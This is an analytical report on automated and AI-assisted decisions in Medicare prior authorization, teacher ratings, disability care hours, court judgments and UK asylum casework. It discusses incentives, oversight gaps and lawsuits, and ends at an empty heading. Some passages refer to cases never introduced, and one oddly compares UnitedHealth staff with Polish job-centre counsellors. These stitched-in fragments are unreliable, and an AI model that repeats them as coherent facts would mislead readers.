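Original Medicare, which the government runs itself, has rarely required prior authorization (approval before treatment), although private insurers routinely do, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026). The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, which began on 1 January 2026, is one of the largest expansions of prior authorization in the program's history, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025).

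The pilot runs until the end of 2031 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Terzo (2026) estimates in *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review* that it could affect 6.4 million people. In each state, one company reviews requests and may use AI to do so. The 13 services subject to review in the first year include steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, fusion of neck vertebrae and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, mainly chose treatments that are not urgent, have published coverage rules and seem prone to waste or fraud.

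There is a reasonable case for checking these treatments. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) cites an estimate that Original Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. It also cites an evaluation of prior authorization for repeated ambulance trips, which found no harm to patients as measured by emergency visits, hospital admissions or deaths. But the checks also burden honest doctors. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports an official's remark that few providers commit fraud, waste or abuse.

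A doctor can request approval in advance, or treat the patient first and submit a claim, which the company reviews before Medicare pays. CMS calls the advance request optional. In *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes doctors' participation as "largely involuntary" because every claim for these services goes through one review or the other. Reviewers had previously examined fewer than 1% of Medicare claims by hand.

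The regional contractors that process Medicare claims still issue the formal denial, but they must follow the WISeR company's decision. GAO therefore concluded that the program "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the WISeR companies. A claims processor who thought a denial was wrong could not pay the claim, so the only human check before an appeal is inside the WISeR company.

### What a company earns from a denial

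CMS pays the regional processors for the cost of reviewing claims, but it pays WISeR companies a share of what Medicare saves when they deny a request. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists four elements, which amount to

payment = B × (1 − d) × p × q.

B is Medicare's average spending on the treatment in that region, and d is a discount for the share of claims that processors would have denied anyway. p is the company's percentage, and q adjusts for the quality of its work. The Connecticut Hospital Association's *DAILY NEWS CLIP* (2026) puts the companies' share at 10–20%.

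Suppose a treatment costs Medicare $5,000, processors used to deny 3% of claims for it, and the company receives 20% of the savings. The company then earns $970 for a denial if it has a full quality score, and nothing for an approval. It pays for the review either way.

The quality adjustment does little to change this. A low quality score cuts payment by only 5–10%, according to records published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, so the company in the example would still earn at least $873. Before publishing them, EFF had sued CMS in March for records of the program. EFF (2026) argued in its complaint that the public could not judge whether WISeR guarded against wrongful denials.

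CMS also withholds or recovers the payment if the doctor resubmits the request successfully or wins an appeal. Doctors may resubmit as often as they like, and the company bears the cost of each new review without earning a second payment. CMS argues that this rewards companies for getting the first decision right. The rule should deter careless denials where doctors persist, but a company earns as much from a wrong denial that nobody contests as from a correct one. If doctors and patients eventually got half the wrong denials in the example overturned, the company would still earn an average of $485 per wrong denial, before its costs. CMS plans regular audits, which could catch some of the wrong denials that stand, and it can withhold payment or remove a company from the program.

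### The clinician who reviews a denial

Software may approve a WISeR request without human involvement, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every denial. This division is sensible because a mistaken denial can leave someone in pain, which is worse than the money wasted by a mistaken approval.

When CMS announced the program, it promised that licensed clinicians would make the final decision on denials, but in describing the payment method, it wrote that the clinician reviews a denial "to confirm the request does not meet Medicare coverage criteria". A clinician who is asked to confirm a denial may look mainly for reasons to support it. CMS requires the reviewer to have an appropriate licence, but its description of this safeguard includes no minimum review time.

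Cohere Health, the contractor for Texas, says its technology is "never used to deny care" and only automates approvals. The company told Medscape that clinicians review more complex cases within three days (*Physicians, Lawsuit Challenge Medicare’s WISeR Prior Auth Experiment*, 2026). The software may still influence denials, because a clinician who receives a request knows that the software did not approve it.

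Early figures suggest that Texas clinicians reverse some refusals. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports approval rates of about 62% on first submission and 84% after a physician's review. If both are shares of all requests, 22 of every 38 requests not approved at first were approved later. Some doctors may have supplied missing documents before the review, so the figures do not show how many of the first refusals were mistakes. A better measure would be how often a clinician, using the same file, approves a request that the software has marked as doubtful. No such figure appears to be public for any of the six companies.

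### Denials and delays in 2026

Virtix Health, WISeR's contractor in Washington State, denied more requests than it approved in the first three months, according to EFF. By comparison, private insurers running Medicare, Medicaid and Affordable Care Act plans denied 12–18% of standard requests in 2025, according to a KFF analysis reported in 1310 WIBA's *Insurer Denials Rise In Medicare Advantage, Medicaid, And Obamacare Plans* (2026). WISeR's denial rate should be higher if CMS was right to suspect that doctors overuse these treatments, but CMS itself questioned Virtix's "denial patterns" in March.

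The total number of denials is uncertain. Terzo reports that two companies denied 5,944 requests in three months, while EFF reports that two companies denied more than 20,000. Both rely on the roughly 1,000 pages that CMS released in the lawsuit.

Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters that CMS sent to four companies between January and March. The companies were supposed to answer requests within three days, but one request went unanswered for 83 days.

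| Company and state | Problems CMS raised | Company's written reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most causes |
| Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients | Blamed technical faults that did not affect clinical review |
| Virtix, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters and questionable denial patterns | None released |
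| Innovaccer, Ohio | Online portal not working after an extended deadline | None released |

Doctors need an explanation of a denial to contest it effectively, so a letter without one weakens the safeguard meant to make wrong denials unprofitable. There is no evidence that companies withheld explanations to weaken it. The launch was rushed, and about a month before it, Innovaccer warned CMS that its software was unfinished. The company planned to approve every request automatically until the software worked. The rules allowed this because only denials need a clinician. Even so, doctors in Ohio complained of waiting weeks for an answer.

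Approval does not guarantee payment either. A surgical practice in Washington State told Medscape that Medicare had rejected claims despite valid authorization numbers. Medicare had coded the claims as "unprocessable", so the practice could not appeal. In a survey of 16 hospitals in the state, procedures that had once taken about two weeks to complete now took four to eight weeks just to get approved. Hanson points out that CMS's letters do not establish whether any patient lost necessary care, but in the released records doctors described patients crying in pain while they waited.

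EFF's lawsuit seeks records and does not challenge any denial. Opponents of the program have turned to Congress. GAO found in May that CMS should have submitted WISeR to Congress before it took effect, but in July the Senate voted 50–46 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. A House committee approved a ban on funding WISeR, but the ban never became law. The temporary budget that keeps WISeR running expires on 11 December 2026, which gives opponents another chance to stop it. CMS has considered adding more urgent services to the program, including cancer treatment and air ambulances.

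### How nH Predict forecasts a stay

In Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to Original Medicare, the government pays an insurer a set amount for each member, so the insurer saves money when a member leaves a nursing home sooner. UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, bought naviHealth in 2020 and with it nH Predict, a program that estimates how long someone will need nursing-home or rehabilitation care after leaving hospital.

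Staff enter details such as the patient's age, diagnosis, living situation and physical abilities. The program compares them with a database of about six million earlier patients and predicts a length of stay and discharge date. The forecast is useful for planning, but it describes what usually happened to similar people, and a patient who heals slowly or catches an infection may need to stay longer.

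Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had turned the forecast into a target. Managers first told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of it and later narrowed the margin to 1%, or about four hours for a 17-day forecast. Former employees said that staff who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal, whereas Polish job-centre counsellors had to justify each change to a profile.

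A physician or another qualified professional still had to review a denial on medical grounds. By then, a case manager with a target to meet had assessed the patient and helped prepare the argument for ending payment. A conscientious physician could reject that argument but would have to rely partly on information the case manager had collected.

UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It says the program is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that its medical directors decide coverage under Medicare's rules and the terms of the member's plan. This could be true even if STAT's account is accurate, because a medical director can make the formal decision while staff work to keep the stay close to the forecast.

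Since 2024, CMS has required Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions on the individual patient's circumstances. In February of that year, it told them that a predicted length of stay cannot by itself justify ending payment. An insurer can nominally comply by citing the prediction along with something else in the patient's file.

### The Senate figures and the Lokken case

In October 2024 the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Refusal of Recovery*, a report on how Medicare Advantage insurers handled requests for care after a hospital stay. UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance business, denied 10.9% of these requests in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Its denial rate for nursing home care rose ninefold between 2019 and 2022.

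The increase came as UnitedHealthcare was automating more of its reviews, but it does not show the effect of nH Predict, because the figures count refusals to pay for care that had not yet begun. The complaints about nH Predict mainly concern payments that stopped partway through a stay. The subcommittee also found that a UnitedHealthcare working group had explored using AI to predict which denials patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed. A company could use such predictions to correct weak denials early or to identify the patients least likely to appeal.

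In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, a proposed class action filed in Minnesota in November 2023, members blame nH Predict for denials of coverage. Gene Lokken was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle. According to the complaint, the insurer stopped paying for his nursing-home care after 19 days of therapy, although his doctors thought he needed more. His family paid about $150,000 for care over the following year, until he died.

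In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty to act in good faith. UnitedHealth's plan documents had told members that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. A court can therefore examine whether they did, and need not decide whether Medicare should have covered each stay. The ruling let the case proceed to evidence about nH Predict's role, which it did not settle.

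### What successful appeals reveal about other denials

The complaint alleges that patients win more than 90% of their appeals against these denials, and it presents this as nH Predict's error rate. But that figure covers only appealed denials, and the complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of members appeal.

Let a be the share of denials that people appeal and r the share of those appeals that succeed. If appeal decisions are always right, at least a × r of all denials were wrong, and at least a × (1 − r) were right. The remaining denials were never appealed, so the true error rate can lie anywhere between a × r and 1 − a × (1 − r).

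| Source of the figures | Denials appealed | Appeals won | Lowest possible error rate | Highest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lokken complaint | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% | 99.98% |
| All Medicare Advantage plans, 2024 | about 10% | about 80% | 8% | 98% |

The second row uses rounded figures from an article that Terzo links to. Based on these figures, the complaint's appeal rate seems too low for Medicare Advantage as a whole, but even at a rate of 10%, almost the entire range remains possible.

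People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, in which case the reversal rate overstates the share of all denials that were wrong. Some of the sickest patients may have strong cases but be unable to appeal, which would have the opposite effect. A successful appeal may also depend on a document the insurer had not seen, so the original decision could have been reasonable at the time.

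Independent doctors should review a random sample of denials, including those that nobody appealed, to estimate the error rate. The federal health department's inspector general did this in 2022 for denials that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers issued in one week of June 2019. The reviewers found that 13% of the prior authorization denials were for care that met Medicare's coverage rules, which is far below the usual reversal rate on appeal. The sample was not limited to nursing-home care or to decisions made with an algorithm, so nH Predict's error rate remains unknown. CMS could commission the same kind of review for WISeR.

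### Secret scores for Houston's teachers

Houston's school district rated teachers with EVAAS, a program owned by the software company SAS. EVAAS estimated a teacher's effect by comparing the progress of the teacher's students in test scores with the average progress of students across Texas. The district used the scores in deciding whether to keep teachers, and it set a goal that at least 85% of those rated ineffective should leave.

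SAS treated the program as a trade secret, as Northpointe did with COMPAS. Houston's officials did not check the scores or hire anyone to check them. A principal could observe lessons and disagree with a rating, but neither the principal nor the teacher could find out whether SAS had calculated it correctly. The teachers' expert witness had more access to the program than any teacher but still could not reproduce the scores.

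Correcting even one mistake was also difficult because the scores depended on one another, so changing one teacher's score could alter others. The district told teachers that it would not promptly recalculate a score once the analysis was complete. The program's design therefore gave officials an administrative reason to leave errors uncorrected.

The teachers' union sued. In May 2017 federal magistrate judge Stephen Smith ruled that the claim of unfair procedure could go to trial, because teachers had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of scores that could be used to dismiss them. He rejected the union's argument that the scores were too inaccurate to use, because the Constitution allows a government to use an imprecise measure if it has a rational reason. The district settled that October and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they had no way to verify.

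The Wisconsin Supreme Court had accepted COMPAS a year earlier partly because Eric Loomis could check the answers entered into it. Smith considered the calculation as well as the data, because a fault in the code could produce a wrong score from correct test results. He did not order SAS to reveal its program. He reasoned that if a company's secrecy prevents a fair procedure, the company can keep its secret but the government must stop using the score for these decisions.

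### Home-care hours in Arkansas

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas assessed disabled people at home and used their own judgment to recommend how many hours of help each person should get. The state then introduced an algorithm from interRAI, an international group of researchers, so that people with similar needs would get similar help whichever nurse they saw. A nurse still visited and asked more than 200 questions, but software used some of the answers to put the person into a group, and the group determined the hours.

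Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help getting out of bed and using the toilet, received 56 hours of home care a week until a new algorithm cut them to 32. The nurse could see how much help she needed but could not restore the hours or explain the cut.

The software also had errors. Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that the company that set it up had used a version that did not account for diabetes. It also handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which affected hundreds of people and mostly lowered their care hours. The errors emerged during lawsuits brought by Legal Aid of Arkansas. An experienced nurse might have noticed that a result made no sense, but the state had removed nurses' authority to act on that.

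In 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order that stopped the state from using the system on the people who had sued. In 2018 a state judge struck down the rule behind the system because officials had not given the public proper notice. The decision did not give people a general right to an assessor with discretion, so the state could introduce another scoring system if it followed the correct procedure.

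### How contractors gain control

Disclosure would have helped most in Houston, where secrecy stopped anyone from checking a score. In Arkansas, researchers had already published the general method, but the state lacked staff who could recognise when the software had applied it wrongly. An agency that buys a formula needs employees who can work through a case by hand and have the authority to correct the result. It can lose that expertise within a few years if new assessors learn only to enter answers.

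Openness and expertise would not remove the pressure that UnitedHealth's former employees described, because a case manager may understand the forecast and still follow it to keep their job. An insurer could instead judge case managers by whether patients recovered or had to return to hospital, and hide the forecast until the case managers had recorded their own view.

WISeR's clinicians are professionally trained and apply published coverage rules, but they work for companies that earn money from denials. CMS could cover the cost of each review whatever the outcome, as it does for the regional processors, or withhold much more money when an audit finds wrong denials. Covering costs would also weaken the companies' incentive to find wasteful treatment, which is part of what the pilot is meant to test. Larger penalties would keep that incentive, but they would work only if the audits included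 denials that patients never appealed.

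## Judges who sign text drafted by generative AI

The contractors' programs in Medicare, Houston and Arkansas produced forecasts, scores and numbers of hours, but generative AI can produce the whole decision, including the facts, the law and the reasons. A judge who sees a COMPAS score must still decide how much weight to give it and explain the sentence, whereas a generated draft already contains a finished argument, and the judge must find what is wrong with it. Checking a citation takes a minute, but a missing fact is much harder to spot because nothing in the draft marks the gap. To find it, the judge has to do the reading that the draft was supposed to save.

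AI drafting also weakens a safeguard that courts rely on. Canada's Federal Court, for example, catches careless visa refusals when the officer's reasons do not fit the evidence. A language model can write plausible reasons for almost any result, so plausible reasons are no longer strong evidence that an official thought about the case.

### Withdrawn orders in New Jersey and Mississippi

On 30 June 2025 Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, issued an opinion in a securities lawsuit. On 20 July Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued a temporary restraining order in a case brought by a teachers' federation. Both judges withdrew their rulings after the defendants' lawyers pointed out mistakes. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, the rulings between them misquoted state law, mentioned people who had no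 part in the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants.

Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the committee, asked both judges what had happened. Neals (2025) replied that a law-school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, against the judge's rule barring generative AI for research or drafting. He had given staff the rule only orally and has since put it in writing. Wingate (2025) replied that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to pull together public information about the case. Both judges wrote that staff had released an early draft before the usual checks.

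If so, review was skipped in these cases rather than done badly. But neither judge says whether he had read the order before it went out in his name. Their letters also share several nearly identical sentences, including one that calls the order "a draft that should have never been docketed", so the letters are not fully independent accounts.

Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft before it reaches him, and staff attach a printed copy of each case the draft cites. These steps should catch invented cases and make it easier for the judge to check real ones. They are less likely to catch misdescribed evidence, unless the second clerk also checks the draft against the case file.

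### *Shahid v. Esaam*

American trial judges often sign orders that the winning side's lawyer has drafted. Nimat Shahid asked a Georgia court to reopen her divorce, arguing that her husband had given notice of the divorce by publication without trying hard enough to find her. The judge refused in an order that the husband's lawyer appears to have written. The order relied on two nonexistent cases that the lawyer had already cited in her written argument.

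In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Court of Appeals of Georgia threw out a trial court order that cited invented cases, and sent the case back for a new hearing. It also fined a lawyer $2,500, the maximum. Of the 15 citations in her appeal brief, 11 were invented or irrelevant, including one that supported a request for legal fees. The judges suspected AI but made no finding about who or what had put the invented cases into the trial court's order.

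Shahid won partly because the error was easy to prove. There was no transcript of the trial court's hearing, and without one Georgia's appeal courts normally presume that the trial judge followed the law. The two nonexistent cases rebutted that presumption. If the draft had misdescribed the evidence given at the hearing, the appeal court would have had no transcript to check it against.

Eleven days after the ruling, a judge of the Fulton County Superior Court in Atlanta issued a *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations* (2025). It covers proposed orders as well as briefs, and applies to lawyers and to people who represent themselves. A second judge of that court issued a similar order in July 2026. These orders make whoever submits a draft responsible for certifying its citations, so they help only when the judge would otherwise have trusted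 the draft.

### The sentence left in an Argentine conviction

In June 2025 a judge in Esquel, in Argentina's Chubut province, convicted Raúl Payalef of robbery and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. The judgment included a line, evidently written by a chatbot to the judge, offering him section IV "re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste". In that section the judge rejected the defence's objections to the two main pieces of evidence, security-camera footage and an expert's comparison of the footage with Payalef and his car.

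In October 2025, the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel annulled a conviction in *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025) after its judges noticed a stray sentence in the judgment which revealed that the trial judge had used generative AI. Neither side had raised it on appeal. Judge Carina Estefanía applied the province's rules on generative AI, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut's *Acuerdo Plenario N° 5435/2025* (2025), which require judges to check all output and protect personal data. She could not trace the trial judge's reasoning because he had not disclosed the tool or his instructions to it. He had also signed the judgment without noticing the stray sentence, which she took as proof of poor supervision, and she thought he might have delegated the decision itself. She wrote that the court would never have discovered his use of AI without that sentence.

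The evidence that the judge delegated the decision is weak. "Re-edited" suggests that the chatbot reworked an existing text, but that text could equally have been the judge's own or an earlier draft by the chatbot. Only a record of the conversation would show which, and the appeal court did not have one.

In March 2026 the province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, reversed the annulment in *Provincia del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*. It held that a court may annul a judgment only for a serious breach of constitutional guarantees or concrete harm to a party, and that doubt about how the judge composed the text is neither. An appeal court reviews the reasons in the judgment. The judge's deliberation is secret, so the judge does not have to account for the tools used in it. The AI rules remain binding on judges, but breaking them does not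 by itself invalidate a ruling. The case went back to a new panel, which must decide the defence's original appeal.

This result is sensible in that it avoids a second trial when the reasoning may be sound and still lets Payalef challenge the evidence against him. But the highest court also requires human control to be real, critical and complete before the judge issues the ruling, and it has left defendants no way to enforce that requirement. If a chatbot writes adequate reasons that the judge never considers, the conviction stands, though the judge may face discipline if somebody finds out.

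### Colombia's test for permitted use

Colombia's Constitutional Court had an easier case, because the judge had disclosed that he used a chatbot. In January 2023 he upheld a ruling that a health insurer could not charge copayments for an autistic boy's treatment. He then questioned ChatGPT 3.5 and copied the questions and answers into his judgment. *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (Corte Constitucional de Colombia, 2024) held that he had not violated due process, because he had reached and justified his decision before consulting the chatbot.

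The court relied on the order in which the judgment presents these steps. That is weak evidence that the judge followed that order, since a judge who asked the chatbot first could write the same judgment. The inference is reasonable here because a lower court had already reached the same result and the judge was open about what he asked the chatbot. A dated note of his provisional decision would have been better evidence.

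The Consejo Superior de la Judicatura (2024), which helps run Colombia's judiciary, says in a guide for judges that they may use AI to find case law, manage files, and correct or summarise text, provided that someone legally qualified checks the result. They may ask a general-purpose chatbot what the law contains, but not how to resolve the case. Judges must interpret the facts, weigh the evidence, give reasons and decide the case themselves. If AI makes the decision without a judge's own assessment, the ruling is invalid.

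The judge must also tell the parties that he or she used AI, explain how the tool works and why it was needed, and identify where its output appears in the ruling. The 2023 judge only partly met these duties. His disclosure was incomplete, some of the answers he copied were inaccurate, and he asked questions aimed at the outcome.

Giammalva Bonfigli's *Copiar y pegar* compares the Colombian ruling with the Esquel annulment and notes that both courts derived their limits from the right to a "natural judge", the judge appointed in advance by law. Chubut's highest court has since made that right hard to invoke, because a defendant would have to prove that the judge delegated the decision without having access to the judge's working materials.

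Colombia's test is demanding. The Constitutional Court warned that checking answers from a chatbot that does not specialise in Colombian law could take more time than the chatbot saves, and it encouraged the judiciary to build its own system. Judges under pressure to save time may therefore skip the checking or the disclosure.

### A disclosed use in a British tax case

In *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), a decision of the First-tier Tribunal (Tax Chamber), Judge Christopher McNall described his own use of AI. Taxpayers in eleven appeals, with about £15 million at stake, wanted documents from the tax authority, HMRC. McNall used the judiciary's private version of Microsoft's Copilot Chat, mainly to summarise the papers. He treated the summaries as a first draft, satisfied himself that they were accurate and did not use AI for legal research.

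The judge thought the case suited AI because it depended on written arguments, with no hearing and no witness whose honesty he had to assess. The file was also manageable, with five written submissions and their enclosures. The parties had written those submissions, so they could easily tell if he had overlooked a point. He granted the application in part, taking what he called "a middle course" between the two sides.

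McNall applied a test that a higher tribunal had recently set, under which a fair reading must show that the judge used "their own independent judgment". His decision passes comfortably, but the test has the same weakness as Chubut's, because a reader who has only the text cannot reliably tell a judge's reasoning from a model's good imitation of it. His account of what he did is therefore more useful than the test, but he gave it voluntarily and, as he points out, judges do not generally have to describe their preparatory work.

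### Systems that draft judgments at scale

McNall chose one small dispute for his first use of AI, but the courts in Shenzhen, in southern China, have built it into their ordinary work. Their system, introduced in June 2024, analyses the facts and legal issues, finds precedents and generates the reasoning for a judgment, according to an article republished by the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025). From July to September that year, civil and commercial judges resolved an average of 49 cases a month each, up from 33 a year earlier.

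The average judge in Shenzhen handled 744 cases in 2025, 249 more than in 2024, according to the court's own announcement (Zheng, 2026, *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*). The AI system now covers 85 procedures in civil, criminal and administrative cases, and courts in dozens more Chinese cities are due to adopt it.

A judge who handles 744 cases over 250 eight-hour working days has about 2 hours 40 minutes for each, including any hearing, compared with about four hours at the 2024 rate. This may be enough, since many cases are simple and judges have assistants, but it leaves judges less time to check each draft than they once had for the whole case.

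The size of the increase is uncertain. The earlier article put the usual workload at nearly 600 cases a year, which would make the rise about 25% instead of 50%. The courts may have counted cases differently, and other changes may have contributed to the rise. More importantly, these figures measure speed, not how well judges review the drafts. Assessing that would require data on how often judges change a draft's reasoning or result, and how often appeals against such judgments succeed.

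Reports from other Chinese courts have the same limitation. In Hainan, judgments take 70% less time to write with a drafting system, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice. The state broadcaster CGTN (2025) describes a judge in Kunshan who used AI to generate more than 70% of a draft judgment after a hearing about a property manager's duty to keep people safe. That share does not show who decided the case, because much of any judgment repeats the parties' details, claims and procedural history, and the judge may have written the part that determined the outcome.

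China's official position is that AI only assists judges. The Supreme People's Court adopted that principle in 2022, and its president repeated it in March 2026, according to Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms* (2026). Shenzhen's own court has acknowledged the risk in guidelines it produced with three research institutions. The guidelines, *司法领域智能体技术应用指南* (孟 and 刘, 2026), warn that AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks in several steps, could leave judges' core powers "hollowed out".

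Portulans Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian Courts* (2025) counts 140 AI systems, some still in development, across 62 Brazilian courts and judicial councils, and argues that the lack of coordination makes them hard for civil society to supervise. By March 2026 the courts had more than 170 AI tools, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice (2026), although not all write text. The supreme court's MARIA can summarise the justices' votes, and officials said at its launch that it would not replace people (MercoPress' *Brazil's STF launches AI writing tool* (2024)).

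OECD's *GaIA* (2026) describes an assistant in Porto Velho that drafts appeal decisions in each judge's own style, to reduce the backlog. Matching the style saves editing, but judges may read a draft less critically when it sounds like something they wrote, and outsiders will find it harder to tell that the judge did not write it.

Brazil's National Council of Justice regulates these tools through Resolution 615/2025. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI Justice Atlas*, the resolution sorts AI systems by risk, has specific provisions on generative AI, and emphasises human oversight and transparency. Judges also receive mandatory training, but the Institute considers compliance a continuing challenge.

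Drafts may change the outcomes of cases as well as save time. Wrong chatbot suggestions made the Los Angeles caseworkers much less accurate than they were without help. The effect on judges may be smaller, because they know their field better than those caseworkers knew benefit rules. But a draft judgment contains far more to check than a multiple-choice answer. The courts adopting Shenzhen's system could measure the effect by withholding the draft in a random sample of cases, as Dane County did with its bail score, and comparing outcomes and successful appeals in cases with and without drafts.

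### What the rules require

All the rules in the table leave the decision to the judge. They differ on checking, and even more on what the parties learn.

| Rules | Checking | Disclosure to the parties |
|---|---|---|
| US federal courts, interim guidance (2025) | Independently verify all AI output | Consider whether to disclose |
| Courts and tribunals guidance applied in *VP Evans* (2025) | Any use must protect the integrity of justice | No general duty to describe preparatory work |
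| Colombia, T-323 (2024) | Verify the information and the tool's suitability | Required, in detail |
| Chubut, as its highest court reads the rules (2026) | Trained staff must review all output before use | Not required in the judgment |

The American guidance is temporary and came out on 31 July 2025, after both of the faulty federal orders. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) describes it as general suggestions, along with a reminder that judges are accountable for any work done with AI.

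Losing parties might attack any ruling in which a judge discloses using AI, which would give judges a reason to keep quiet about it. A duty to disclose every use would also be hard to apply because, as Neals notes, ordinary legal research tools now contain AI. A narrower rule could require disclosure only when AI has drafted the facts or the reasons. The parties, who know the facts best, would then know to look for invented or missing ones.

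### Comparison with drafts by clerks and lawyers

Defenders of AI drafting can reply that judges have long signed opinions drafted by clerks and orders drafted by lawyers, and have remained responsible for them. The American cases partly support this reply. In New Jersey and Mississippi a staff member used the AI tool, and in Georgia the draft apparently came from a lawyer. A judge who signed a lawyer's order without looking up the two cases it cited would have been careless before generative AI too.

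Clerks and lawyers are more accountable for their drafts than a chatbot is. A judge can ask a clerk why a draft omits a witness, and a clerk who has read the file can answer or admit to being unsure. Courts can discipline clerks and fine lawyers. Judges also know that a lawyer's draft favours the lawyer's client, so they have reason to read it sceptically, and the other side usually gets to object. A judge can ask a chatbot for its reasons too, but the answer is more generated text that needs checking, and nobody can penalise the chatbot for a mistake. The judge remains responsible on paper in every system described here, but in practice that responsibility depends on someone discovering the error.

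Polished writing used to be some evidence of work. A clerk who wrote twenty pages of organised reasoning had probably spent days with the file, so a judge could reasonably check the draft less closely. A chatbot can produce the same twenty pages in minutes, even if it wasn't given the whole file. Courts can then increase each judge's caseload, as Shenzhen's have, until reading time is the main limit on output.

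A clerk who misunderstands a rule affects one judge's cases, but a shared drafting system that misstates the rule can repeat the mistake in every court that uses it, much as Michigan's practice of averaging wages produced thousands of false fraud findings. Mistakes in published rulings can spread further because other people cite them. Neals and Wingate both gave this as a reason for removing their faulty orders from public view.

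A shared system has the advantage that its operators can correct a fault once for every court, whereas nobody can correct a thousand clerks at the same time, but the operators have to find the fault first. Invented cases are the easiest errors to find because software can check whether a citation exists. A system that regularly underweights one kind of evidence would produce judgments that each look reasonable, and a court would notice the pattern only by comparing many of them with the case files.

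## Officials who decide from AI-written summaries and drafts

A judge who receives a generated draft can at least see its conclusion and disagree with it. British asylum caseworkers write the decision themselves, but a language model summarises the applicant's interview and the official information about the applicant's country. The summary contains no recommendation to override, but if it omits a fact that would have changed the result, a caseworker who relies on it may never learn of that fact.

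### The Home Office's two asylum tools

The Asylum Case Summarisation tool (ACS) turns the transcript of an asylum interview, which can run to more than 50 pages, into a short document. The Asylum Policy Search tool (APS) is a chatbot that finds and summarises the Home Office's notes on conditions in each country. Both use OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026 by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group. All asylum caseworkers have had APS since July 2025 and ACS since April 2026.

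The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes the tools as aids that cannot replace any part of the decision. Caseworkers are supposed to open the full country note as well as read the chatbot's answer. In a reply to Parliament reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), the minister Alex Norris said they must also read all the evidence in a claim.

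Lawyers who wrote an opinion for Open Rights Group stress that both tools "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider", according to the immigration law site EIN. A caseworker can read a summary instead of the relevant pages, whereas an ordinary search tool directs the caseworker to them.

### What the pilot measured

The Home Office tested the tools in 2024 by comparing caseworkers who had them with caseworkers who did not. The caseworkers logged the details of their own cases.

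| | Interview summaries (ACS) | Country search (APS) |
|---|---|---|
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Effect found on decision quality | None | None |

Caseworkers with a summary spent 23 minutes, or 32%, less time reviewing a transcript than those without one. This implies that they took about 49 minutes, compared with about 72 for those without a summary.

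The finding on decision quality is much weaker than it looks. Staff rechecked some decisions from each group and found that similar shares met the standard, but the Home Office does not say how many they rechecked. More importantly, specialists had read every summary and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete before caseworkers saw them, so the pilot could not measure how faulty summaries affect decisions.

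The Home Office interviewed 11 caseworkers about ACS to find out whether they relied too much on its summaries, and none thought the summary had influenced a decision. People are not good judges of this. The Los Angeles caseworkers, for example, had almost no idea how accurate their chatbot was. And if a summary leaves out a fact that the caseworker never sees, the caseworker can't report how the omission affected the decision.

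*AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing for Parliament, cites the pilot's finding that 23% of caseworkers lacked full confidence in the summaries. Only 26 people answered the survey, so the figure apparently represents six of them. It is poor evidence for or against the tool.

Even if the finding of equal quality had been sound, it would have meant only that decisions matched a low standard. EIN's *Five reports by independent immigration inspector published* describes an inspection of asylum casework in the second half of 2025, which found that decision quality had fallen to an "unacceptable level". The main decision-making units had missed their quality targets for more than two years, including during the pilot. In one internal check of 47 decisions to grant asylum, 37 lacked sufficient evidence. ACS did not cause this decline, because it was not yet in general use.

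### Summaries in live use

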